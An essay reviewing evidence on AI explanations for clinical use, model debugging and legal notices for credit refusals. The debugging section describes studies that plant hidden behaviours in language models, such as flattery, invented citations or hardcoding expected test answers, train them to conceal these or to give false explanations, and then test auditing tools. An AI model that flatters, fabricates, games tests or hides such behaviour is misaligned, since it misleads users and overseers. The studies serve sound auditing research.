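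Lago and colleagues compared two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion whose position was known exactly, and tested location and fidelity separately. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how much each one mattered, while Eigen CAM displays the main pattern in the network's internal activity. Ablation CAM matched the lesions better. To test fidelity, they randomized layers of the network and, in a separate test, covered the region each heatmap marked most strongly and ran the detector again. Ablation CAM was also more faithful on the covering test, because covering its region lowered the detector's accuracy, while covering Eigen CAM's region largely did not.

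One of their examples is less convincing. They count a heatmap as higher in fidelity because it changed a great deal when they covered its hottest region, even though the detector's prediction stayed the same. The unchanged prediction seems to be evidence that the detector did not need that region, even if the heatmap moved to another part of the image.

Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave saliency heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the explanations they saw. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident", a problem that neither test covers. Even a perfectly faithful and well-placed heatmap can leave out the model's confidence, which can be the most useful fact for a surgeon deciding whether to follow a prediction.

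### A scorecard for medical devices

Lago and colleagues put the separate tests together in a scorecard that could accompany a medical device. Its descriptive half names the explanation method, its intended users and task, its known failures and how the developers validated it. The other half reports four results:

| Criterion | Question | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Add noise or rotate the image |
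| Plausibility | Does the explanation match what experts would point to? | Compare it with marked lesions |
| Fidelity | Does it match what the model used? | Randomize the model or remove features |
| Usefulness | Does it help clinicians do the task? | Have clinicians work with and without it |

Usefulness has two parts, clinical relevance and interpretability. Lago and colleagues say that only studies with medical professionals can measure it. Their case study covers only the first three criteria.

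Keeping the results separate on the card lets a hospital use the one that fits its purpose. A team checking a model for faults should go by fidelity rather than plausibility, or it could reject a heatmap like the one that exposed a classifier's reliance on background information. A doctor at the bedside should go by usefulness, and that result should include how often doctors overruled wrong predictions.

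The scorecard is a research proposal by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, and the agency does not require it. However, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. According to the University of Michigan account of the 2023 trial, the agency called on developers in its guidance at the time to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians could review it.

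These rules are based on the idea that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians saw heatmaps of the evidence and still followed the biased models. A regulator who wants independent review would learn more by testing clinicians with some wrong recommendations than by checking that the explanation is on the screen.

### Validation instead of explanation

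*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that current methods cannot provide reassurance about decisions for individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of an X-ray the model relied on but not which feature it used there, so the doctor has to guess and may assume it was the one she would have used. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore wanted developers to validate models thoroughly, including on patients from elsewhere, and did not want regulators to require explanations. They accepted that explanations could help developers look for faults across a whole model.

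The later trials mostly support them on single predictions, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also concludes that verification is a more reliable route to trustworthy AI than explanation. But Markus and colleagues, who recommend validation as a complement to explanation, note that testing a medical system well enough before doctors use it can be hard, and that repeating a test on new data is slow when hospitals record data differently. Testers also have to think of what to test for, and nobody would have thought to check whether a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective.

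A doctor could also object that validation measures the network's accuracy across many patients, while she has to decide about one. If tests at six hospitals show that the network is right about 85% of patients, she still doesn't know whether her patient is among the other 15%. The objection is fair, but an explanation addresses it only if it helps her spot the network's errors, and most of the explanations tested in the trials did not.

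A confidence score for each prediction is a more direct attempt to warn doctors when a model may be wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with the help of a model that reported its uncertainty. They still agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions. Explaining the sources of uncertainty then moved their confidence in the right direction when the prediction was correct, or when it was wrong and the model had reported high uncertainty. The study reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the ones doctors most need help to catch. Five experts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that scores and explanations can miss the same errors.

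For decisions about whether to follow a prediction, a hospital should put validation first and add explanations only if a trial shows that they help doctors overrule mistakes. Patients want a reason rather than an error rate, so validation cannot replace explanations when the purpose is to talk to them.

### What a patient needs to hear

Markus and colleagues hold that interpretability matters most for such conversations. This looks partly right, although the trials above do not test it directly because they measured how clinicians behave.

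How much the network's workings matter to the patient depends on how much the doctor relied on its score. If the doctor kept the patient in hospital because her heart failure had worsened, and would have done so without the score, the doctor can give that reason and leave out the network. If the doctor kept her only because of the score, a truthful explanation has to include what the score was based on.

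In that case, it may be enough to say in one sentence that the model rated the patient's risk as high, mainly because of three admissions in the past year. But in the attribution for her score, postcode came second, ahead of medicines. Leaving out either factor makes the explanation easier to follow. Omitting the medicines probably does her no harm, but omitting the postcode conceals the factor she would be most likely to object to. A doctor can leave out facts for the patient's sake as long as they would not change what the patient would accept or dispute.

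The short formats that Markus and colleagues recommend for social purposes can also mislead patients. One of their examples is a counterfactual that gives a patient the insulin level at which a model would put her risk of diabetes at 51%. This can be exactly true of the model, but a patient will probably hear it as medical advice, which a fact about the model cannot support. The doctor has to add a warning, even though it makes the explanation longer.

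Markus and colleagues are right that a patient gains nothing from a faithful explanation she cannot understand. But they contrast clinical use too sharply with verification. Jabbour's clinicians were trying to judge a model, and they failed because they lacked an explanation they could understand.

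## Debugging: explanations for the people who build the model

The clinicians in Jabbour's trial could only follow a biased model or ignore it. A developer can repair the model, but a false explanation may lead them to change the wrong part. Suppose the hospital's network flags too many healthy patients from one postcode, and an explanation wrongly attributes these errors to the number of medicines. The developer removes that input and retrains the network. It still flags the same patients, and it now predicts less well for everyone else because the number of medicines was useful.

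Debugging therefore looks like the clearest case for putting fidelity first. Developers have time to study an explanation and know what its numbers mean. They also need help finding faults that test scores don't reveal. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes models that are right for the wrong reasons. These faults are hard to spot in the predictions, and the usual performance measures don't detect them when the test data resemble the training data.

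### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks predicted best. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

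The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

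The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have dealt with asthma, perhaps by removing it from the inputs, but they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also got extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

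Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, and trained a generalized additive model with 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of logistic regression (0.843) or random forests (0.846). The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

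A developer can delete the asthma term from this model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, and the other terms stay as they were. This works because the explanation is the model. Deleting a rule from a surrogate would not change the network it imitates.

The case supports fidelity less directly than it seems to, because the rule that first exposed the fault came from a separate rule-based model trained on the same patients, not from an explanation of the neural networks. That was enough to reveal a misleading pattern in the data, which any accurate model was likely to learn. But the rule-based model had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody in the 1990s noticed the faults involving those conditions, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by AAAS.

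Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not settle what counts as a fault. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers can test explanations more systematically by deliberately building faults into models. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tried four kinds of fault on image classifiers. In one, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of sky and bamboo without any animals with 97% accuracy. Heatmaps from all the explanation methods tested gave weight to the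 background.

The heatmaps did worse on the other faults. When 10% of the training images had the wrong label, the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much like the one from a model trained with the right label. Both heatmaps could be faithful, because a classifier may rely on the same part of a dog whether it has learned to label the animal a dog or a bird. In that case, a faithful heatmap cannot reveal the mistake. With some methods, the heatmaps also barely changed when the researchers reset the network's upper layers to random values, as in the randomization tests. Pictures of a kind the model had never seen sometimes produced normal-looking heatmaps.

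In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. Across the three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 1, 2 and 1 for a model trained on wrong labels. But participants rejected the second model because its predictions were wrong, and seldom because of the heatmaps. For a model that relied on backgrounds, most participants said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it, and the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on predictions in a subject they know nothing about.

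These participants could at least see the suspicious background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the developer doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures, and gave one class in each set a false cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made it switch more than 85% of them to that class.

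When the researchers gave the faulty hand X-ray models images with the tag, the heatmaps marked it. Their similarity to an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But heatmaps from sound models, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer who saw the tag marked could easily have repaired a sound model. No method reliably revealed the blur.

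On X-rays without the tag, the heatmaps gave no usable warning. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's heatmaps were only weakly similar to the sound model's (0.35 to 0.39), but a developer normally has no sound model to compare against. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image, so the developer's choice of images matters as much as the method's fidelity.

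The study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group about possible false cues and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three aids: SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV, which scores how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model) to 5 (definitely would):

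| Model and participants | Predictions alone | Heatmaps | Training images | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, uninformed | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound, informed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty, uninformed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty, informed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made uninformed people more doubtful about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Only informed people using TCAV rejected it, and TCAV helps only when the user already suspects a specific problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for unknown cues. Still, the 2022 study of informed and uninformed people gives developers good reason not to treat heatmaps that show no problem as evidence of a sound model.

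### Data scientists who trusted the tools

The participants in these studies were judging someone else's model from a few pictures. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave data scientists a task closer to their daily work. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built six such problems into the task, which used US census data on income. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as might happen when missing values are filled in carelessly. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

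Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model, six using a generalized additive model and five using SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for a separate model. On average they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four noticed the problem with age. Another saw the spike at age 38 and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

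In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw unfaithful charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These charts lowered people's confidence in the model but did not significantly change how ready people thought it was for deployment or how many voiced suspicions. More experienced people gave lower deployment ratings.

People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. But very few in either group could accurately describe what the charts' scores measured (5.6% for explanations of single predictions and 1.9% for explanations of the whole model). The additive model's charts described it exactly, so fidelity alone did not prevent misunderstanding. Kaur and colleagues had no group that worked without a tool, so their study cannot show whether people found more problems with the tools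 than they would have by looking through the data.

### Explanations against simpler methods in language models

Recent work on language models does include such comparisons, with AI agents in place of human developers. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some copies also learned to state their true rule, some learned to state a false rule based on different facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and wrote down its guess at the rule. A second AI model used that guess to predict 90 more decisions.

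| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, models that explain truthfully | Accuracy, models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a gradient-based attribution | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% |

True explanations raised accuracy by almost nine points. False ones lowered it by two, which is within the margin of error. The drop may have been small because the investigator could check the explanations against ten real decisions. But with false explanations, the investigator named facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance, and was worse at identifying the facts that the model really used. This is fairly direct evidence that false explanations can lead debuggers to the wrong facts, which is the main reason to want fidelity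 in debugging.

The explanation tools compare less well with a simple program that used no information from inside the model. The program generated small decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions and took a vote among them. For the models that gave false explanations, it reached 78.5%, almost the same as RelP. It had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a decision tree, which a developer would not normally know.

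Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 versions of a larger language model one hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behaviour, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for a text, then gave the investigator the suspect model's continuations. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered success by nearly four points. Collecting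 more examples of a model's behaviour helped more than explaining its internal activity, and it is close to what a developer does when going through a model's errors.

Both experiments used behaviours that researchers had planted by narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

There is less evidence about human developers. *HiBug2* (2025) describes a tool that groups an image classifier's errors by what they have in common. All four practitioners who tried it preferred it to an earlier version, but the study did not record whether they repaired anything. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) looked at both perceptions and repairs when a language model rewrote Python error messages for programmers. People saw benefits in the new messages, but the messages did not reliably help them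 fix more bugs or fix them faster. That study concerned ordinary code, where a bug is usually easier to locate than in a trained model.

### Explanations that nobody can search

Some failures in the hidden-behaviour experiment happened even though the explanations contained the right information. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The raw readouts were also too long and noisy for the agents to use, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter them in several stages. They think the problem may shrink as agents become more capable.

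The hospital would have the same difficulty with a large additive model. Caruana and colleagues also trained one on 3,956 features to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, each an exact part of the model. Nobody could inspect them all, so the paper shows the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. Such a list would omit a term that wrongly treats a rare disease as protective, because that term lowers the risk. An analyst would find it only if they happened to pick a patient with that disease and looked at the terms that lowered the risk.

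For large models, Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance. The order then depends on how importance is measured. A term for a rare disease hardly affects overall accuracy, so sorting by accuracy would put it near the bottom. Sorting by the largest effect a term can have on any single patient would put it nearer the top. Debugging therefore needs interpretability too, but of a different kind than a patient needs. A developer can cope with technical language and a long document, but must be able to find the suspicious part.

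### Fidelity near the failure

A developer who already has a list of failures needs an explanation that is accurate for those failures, but not necessarily for other cases. Suppose the network wrongly flags 60 of 1,000 patients. Rules that match the network for all 60 can help show why it flags them, even if they often differ from it for the other 940. Similarly, an accident investigator needs a surrogate that is accurate in emergencies.

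A repair can change more than the behaviour it was meant to fix. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that changing one internal feature of a language model often affects several behaviours, and doesn't always have the same effect on similar inputs. In one case they cite, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalize to ordinary web text. A developer who wants to change such a feature needs to know what else it affects, and can find out by testing the changed model on other inputs.

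A developer looking for faults that nobody has noticed has no known failure to focus the explanation on, so the explanation has to cover as much of the model as possible. This is why the pneumonia researchers could not accept a neural network even though they could have fixed its one known fault.

### Testing the repair instead

Lee and colleagues want every debugging claim to come with a predicted effect and a clear criterion for failure. "The network flags these 60 patients because of their postcode" meets that standard. Before repairing anything, the developer can change only the postcode in those patients' records and see whether the flags disappear, which tests the fidelity of the one claim that the repair depends on.

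Testing an explanation only after the repair gives weaker evidence. Suppose the developer removes postcode, retrains the network and finds that it now wrongly flags 20 patients instead of 60. Retraining alone can change which patients a network gets wrong, so the developer should also retrain it several times with postcode left in. If those networks also wrongly flag about 20 patients, postcode was probably not the cause. A hospital that only wants fewer false alarms could still use the new network, but a developer who relied on the explanation when building the next model would be mistaken.

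A test also has to use data that can expose the fault, and the pneumonia data could not. Asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so they too had died less often. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would have predicted their deaths less accurately than the faulty one. To show that the repair was right, researchers would have had to withhold intensive care from some asthma patients, which would be unethical. The case for the repair rested on what doctors knew about asthma and on their ability to see how the model used it.

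## Legal notices and audits: explanations that can be contested

A developer can test an explanation by changing a few records and running the model again, but someone who has been refused a loan has only the bank's letter to go on. She has to work out from it whether the bank made a mistake, whether it broke the law, and what would get her a loan next time.

A letter of this kind is a *notice*. It tells the affected person why a decision went against her, so that she can contest it. The notice has to be readable because she may know nothing about statistics, and it has to be true because she will act on it. An *audit* is an examination of the system by an expert body such as a regulator. Auditors can spend weeks on the details and run the model themselves, so they can work with an explanation that is hard to read, as long as it is true.

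### The Court of Justice on a refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

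The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how.

This requires both fidelity and interpretability. The description has to match the procedure actually applied, so a fluent paragraph that a language model generated without information about how the score was produced would not do. The customer also has to be able to understand it. The Court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The hospital's list of 4,201 weights would fail for the same reason.

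The Court did not ask for a complete explanation, so the customer does not need to be able to work out anyone else's score. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

Markus and colleagues count the right to an explanation as a form of social interaction, the purpose for which they rank interpretability above fidelity. The ruling instead requires an explanation to be both clear and true. This is better for contesting a decision, because a customer given a clear but false reason will dispute the wrong thing.

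When a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A single refusal can therefore produce two explanations, a detailed one for the authority or court and a readable one for the customer.

But the GDPR's rule on automated decisions has a large gap, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan because an AI system recommended it. The rule applies only if the employee just rubber-stamps the recommendation.

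### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some of those cases. *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it matters most when an employee acts on a system's recommendation.

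It is less clear how much the organization has to say about the model itself. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reads the article narrowly, as entitling the applicant to learn where the system's output entered the procedure and how much it counted, but not how the system produced it. On this reading, a bank might satisfy the article by telling an applicant that its system rated her as high-risk, that an employee reviewed the rating, and that the bank refuses most people with that rating.

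BEUC, a federation of European consumer organizations that campaigned for the article, takes a much broader view in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful information" should carry over to the AI Act, so an explanation should include the data used and how the system reached its result.

The wording favours the narrow reading, because the GDPR mentions "the logic involved" and Article 86 does not. But BEUC has the better argument about purpose, because if employees nearly always follow the score, an applicant who learns only that her score was bad has very little to contest.

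It is also not entirely clear when the right in Article 86 begins. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The full list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for Article 86, so the general date still applies to it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reaches the same conclusion, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that how far the right applies in practice depends on the later timetable.

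The text gives that second view some support. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not apply to them until December 2027. A bank could argue that its system is not legally high-risk until then. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. Under it, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this would exempt a bank that keeps its present system. So the right is formally in force, but an applicant whom a bank refuses today may struggle to use it. Her rights under the GDPR do not depend on this timetable.

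### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for much longer. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and their implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit.

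Shanklin and colleagues explain that, under the regulator's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This requires fidelity more explicitly than Article 86 does. But the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "too many recent credit inquiries" without explaining further, whereas the European Court wants people to understand how a company used their data.

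In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued guidance confirming that the duty applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with a lot of other guidance. A 2026 rule then removed from Regulation B the *effects test*, under which a lender's practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, even without intent. Neither change exempted complex models from the duty to give accurate reasons, or changed that duty in any other way. The statute, the notice requirement and the official interpretation all remain, along with the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

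Congress wanted these notices to deter discrimination, because lenders who know they must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application. A false notice defeats both purposes, for example by citing an innocuous reason when the real one was the applicant's sex. But when several notices would be true, a lender's method may not select the one that best informs the applicant.

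### Choosing two reasons out of four

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons, but its official interpretation describes two acceptable ones. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can rank the reasons differently, and a notice based on either would be accurate. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for savings, where people who just passed average 25 and all applicants average 15. She scores 20 for length of employment, where the two averages are 30 and 32. The first method puts savings first, because she is 15 points below average on savings and 10 below on employment. The second puts employment first, because she is 12 points below average on employment and 5 below on savings.

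Both methods suit a scorecard that adds up points. For more complex models, in which factors can interact, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

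Shanklin and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example. An applicant has a short credit history ($H$), high utilization ($U$, meaning that she has used up much of her credit limit), a delinquency ($D$, a late payment) and several recent inquiries ($Q$). Each letter is 1 if she has the problem and 0 if she matches the reference profile. Her extra risk, measured in log-odds, is

$$s = 4HU + 3D + 2.5Q$$

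The short credit history and the high utilization add 4 only when they occur together. Utilization therefore adds 4 to a group of factors only if the group already includes the short history. The Shapley average gives equal weight to groups with and without the short history, so utilization and credit history each get 2.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
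| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons will name the delinquency and the inquiries, but correcting the credit history or the utilization would lower her risk more than correcting either named factor. Suppose the bank would lend to her if her risk fell by 3.5, and the utilization figure is a clerical error. Correcting that figure would be enough to get her the loan, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

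Ranking factors by the last column instead can also mislead. If a penalty of 4 applied when *either* the history or the utilization was bad, and she had both problems, the last column would show 0 for both, and the notice would leave out the largest penalty. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, and they find that the law supports neither ranking outright. Shapley values avoid counting a joint effect twice, which is a reason to use them if "principal" means responsible for the largest share of the difference. The notice's educational purpose is a reason against them.

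A notice with all four reasons would be complete but longer, and the applicant still wouldn't learn from it that one correction might be enough. A sentence such as "Lower utilization alone would have changed our decision" would help her more than either list, if it is true.

The law gives clearer support on the choice of reference profile. Nair and colleagues allow several profiles, but their example uses an applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal. Suppose the refused applicant has five years of credit history, the same as people who just pass, while the 75th-percentile profile has 15. If the bank compares her with the 75th-percentile profile, its notice may cite her short history, even though it accepts people with just as much. She wants to know why the bank refused her when it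 accepted others, and comparing her with someone who barely passed comes closer to answering that.

FinRegLab, a US research organization, and the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess tested commercial and open-source tools for this task in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to a refusal, but no tool was best at everything. These results help lenders choose software, but they depend on what counts as a good reason. In the example above, a tool that ranks by Shapley values and one that ranks by single corrections could both work as designed and name entirely different factors.

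### What an applicant reads into a notice

A true notice can also mislead if readers infer more than it states. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. This counterfactual is correct, because the model would approve someone exactly like her with that balance.

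She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will have the money at 34. Her plan assumes that the model would also approve her at 34 and with the higher income, and that a balance of $15,000 would do at least as well as $14,000, but the counterfactual guarantees none of this. A complex model might approve only applicants close to one combination of age, income and balance. A sensible bank would probably not use such a model, but the applicant has no way of knowing whether hers does.

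Günther and colleagues propose that the bank attach an *explanation card* that states what the applicant may conclude. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit records rejects an applicant who has no savings, and the advice on his card is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card states that this advice holds for any larger amount and whatever his housing, but no longer holds if he opens a checking account. It also states that a new job or more dependants could change the result.

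Few people would have guessed the condition about the checking account, and an applicant who opened one to put his savings in order could have lost the loan as a result. The bank can find such conditions because it has the model. Günther and colleagues also prove that a counterfactual is informative, in their technical sense, if it has a guaranteed region of stability around it, and that it is not informative if it is unstable both around itself and around the applicant's own record.

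The card is longer than the counterfactual alone, but it makes wrong conclusions less likely. If the region of stability turns out to be tiny, the applicant learns before she reapplies that the advice is nearly worthless.

A notice may not settle an applicant's dispute even if she understands it correctly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate for legal purposes, and calls for "justifiable AI" instead. A faithful notice can establish that the model relied on her postcode, but however faithful it is, it cannot establish whether a bank may refuse people for that reason. She still needs to be told truthfully that her postcode counted before she can raise that question.

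### When the lender would rather not be challenged

Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022) make a more general objection in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They argue that the people who give and receive an explanation in these settings usually have opposed interests. The applicant wants grounds to challenge a decision that the bank wants to uphold. A complex model also has no single correct post-hoc explanation, because different methods and settings give different results. The bank chooses the method and settings, and the applicant cannot check those choices without access to the model. The bank can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, so the explanation does not provide the transparency the law was meant to secure.

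A party with an interest in the outcome can make an explanation misleading without stating anything false. In the credit example, if the bank suspects that its utilization data contain errors, it can rank factors by Shapley values and send a notice that truthfully cites late payments and inquiries but leaves out utilization.

One reply, from Rudin, is that lenders should use intrinsically interpretable models. That would solve part of the problem, because an outsider with the formula could check every claim about it, but the bank could still choose which reasons to give. The formula in the credit example is completely known and fits on one line, yet there are two defensible answers to which reasons are the principal ones. Bordt and colleagues attribute this freedom to the ambiguity of post-hoc explanations, but some of it comes from asking for two reasons when four factors interact.

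A regulator could reduce that freedom by fixing the method in advance, for example by requiring lenders to compare applicants with people who narrowly passed. The bank could then no longer pick the reference profile that gave the most convenient reasons, though the fixed method would sometimes produce unhelpful ones.

Explanation cards are another reply, and two of the people who proposed them, Bordt and von Luxburg, also wrote the 2022 critique. A card commits the provider to definite claims. "Postcode contributed 0.14" is hard to prove wrong, but "you will get the loan if you save 100 Deutschmarks and do not open a checking account" is false if the model refuses such a person. That makes it easier to hold a bank responsible for its explanation. But the bank still writes the card, and the applicant can test it only by following the advice and applying again, so someone with access to the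 model has to check it for her.

### What auditors can find that applicants cannot

An auditor can check notices directly by taking a sample of refusals, correcting the factors that each notice names, running the model again and recording how often the decision changes. She can also correct factors that the notices don't name. In the credit example, this second test would show that the notice omitted utilization.

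Audits can also reveal patterns that no single notice contains. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people and tells each one the two factors that counted most. Postcode comes third for 600 of them, so it appears in none of their notices. Each notice may be a fair account of one decision, and no applicant would suspect anything. An auditor with only the model and the records could change the postcode in all 1,000 records, and might find that 140 of these people would have got their loans if they had lived elsewhere.

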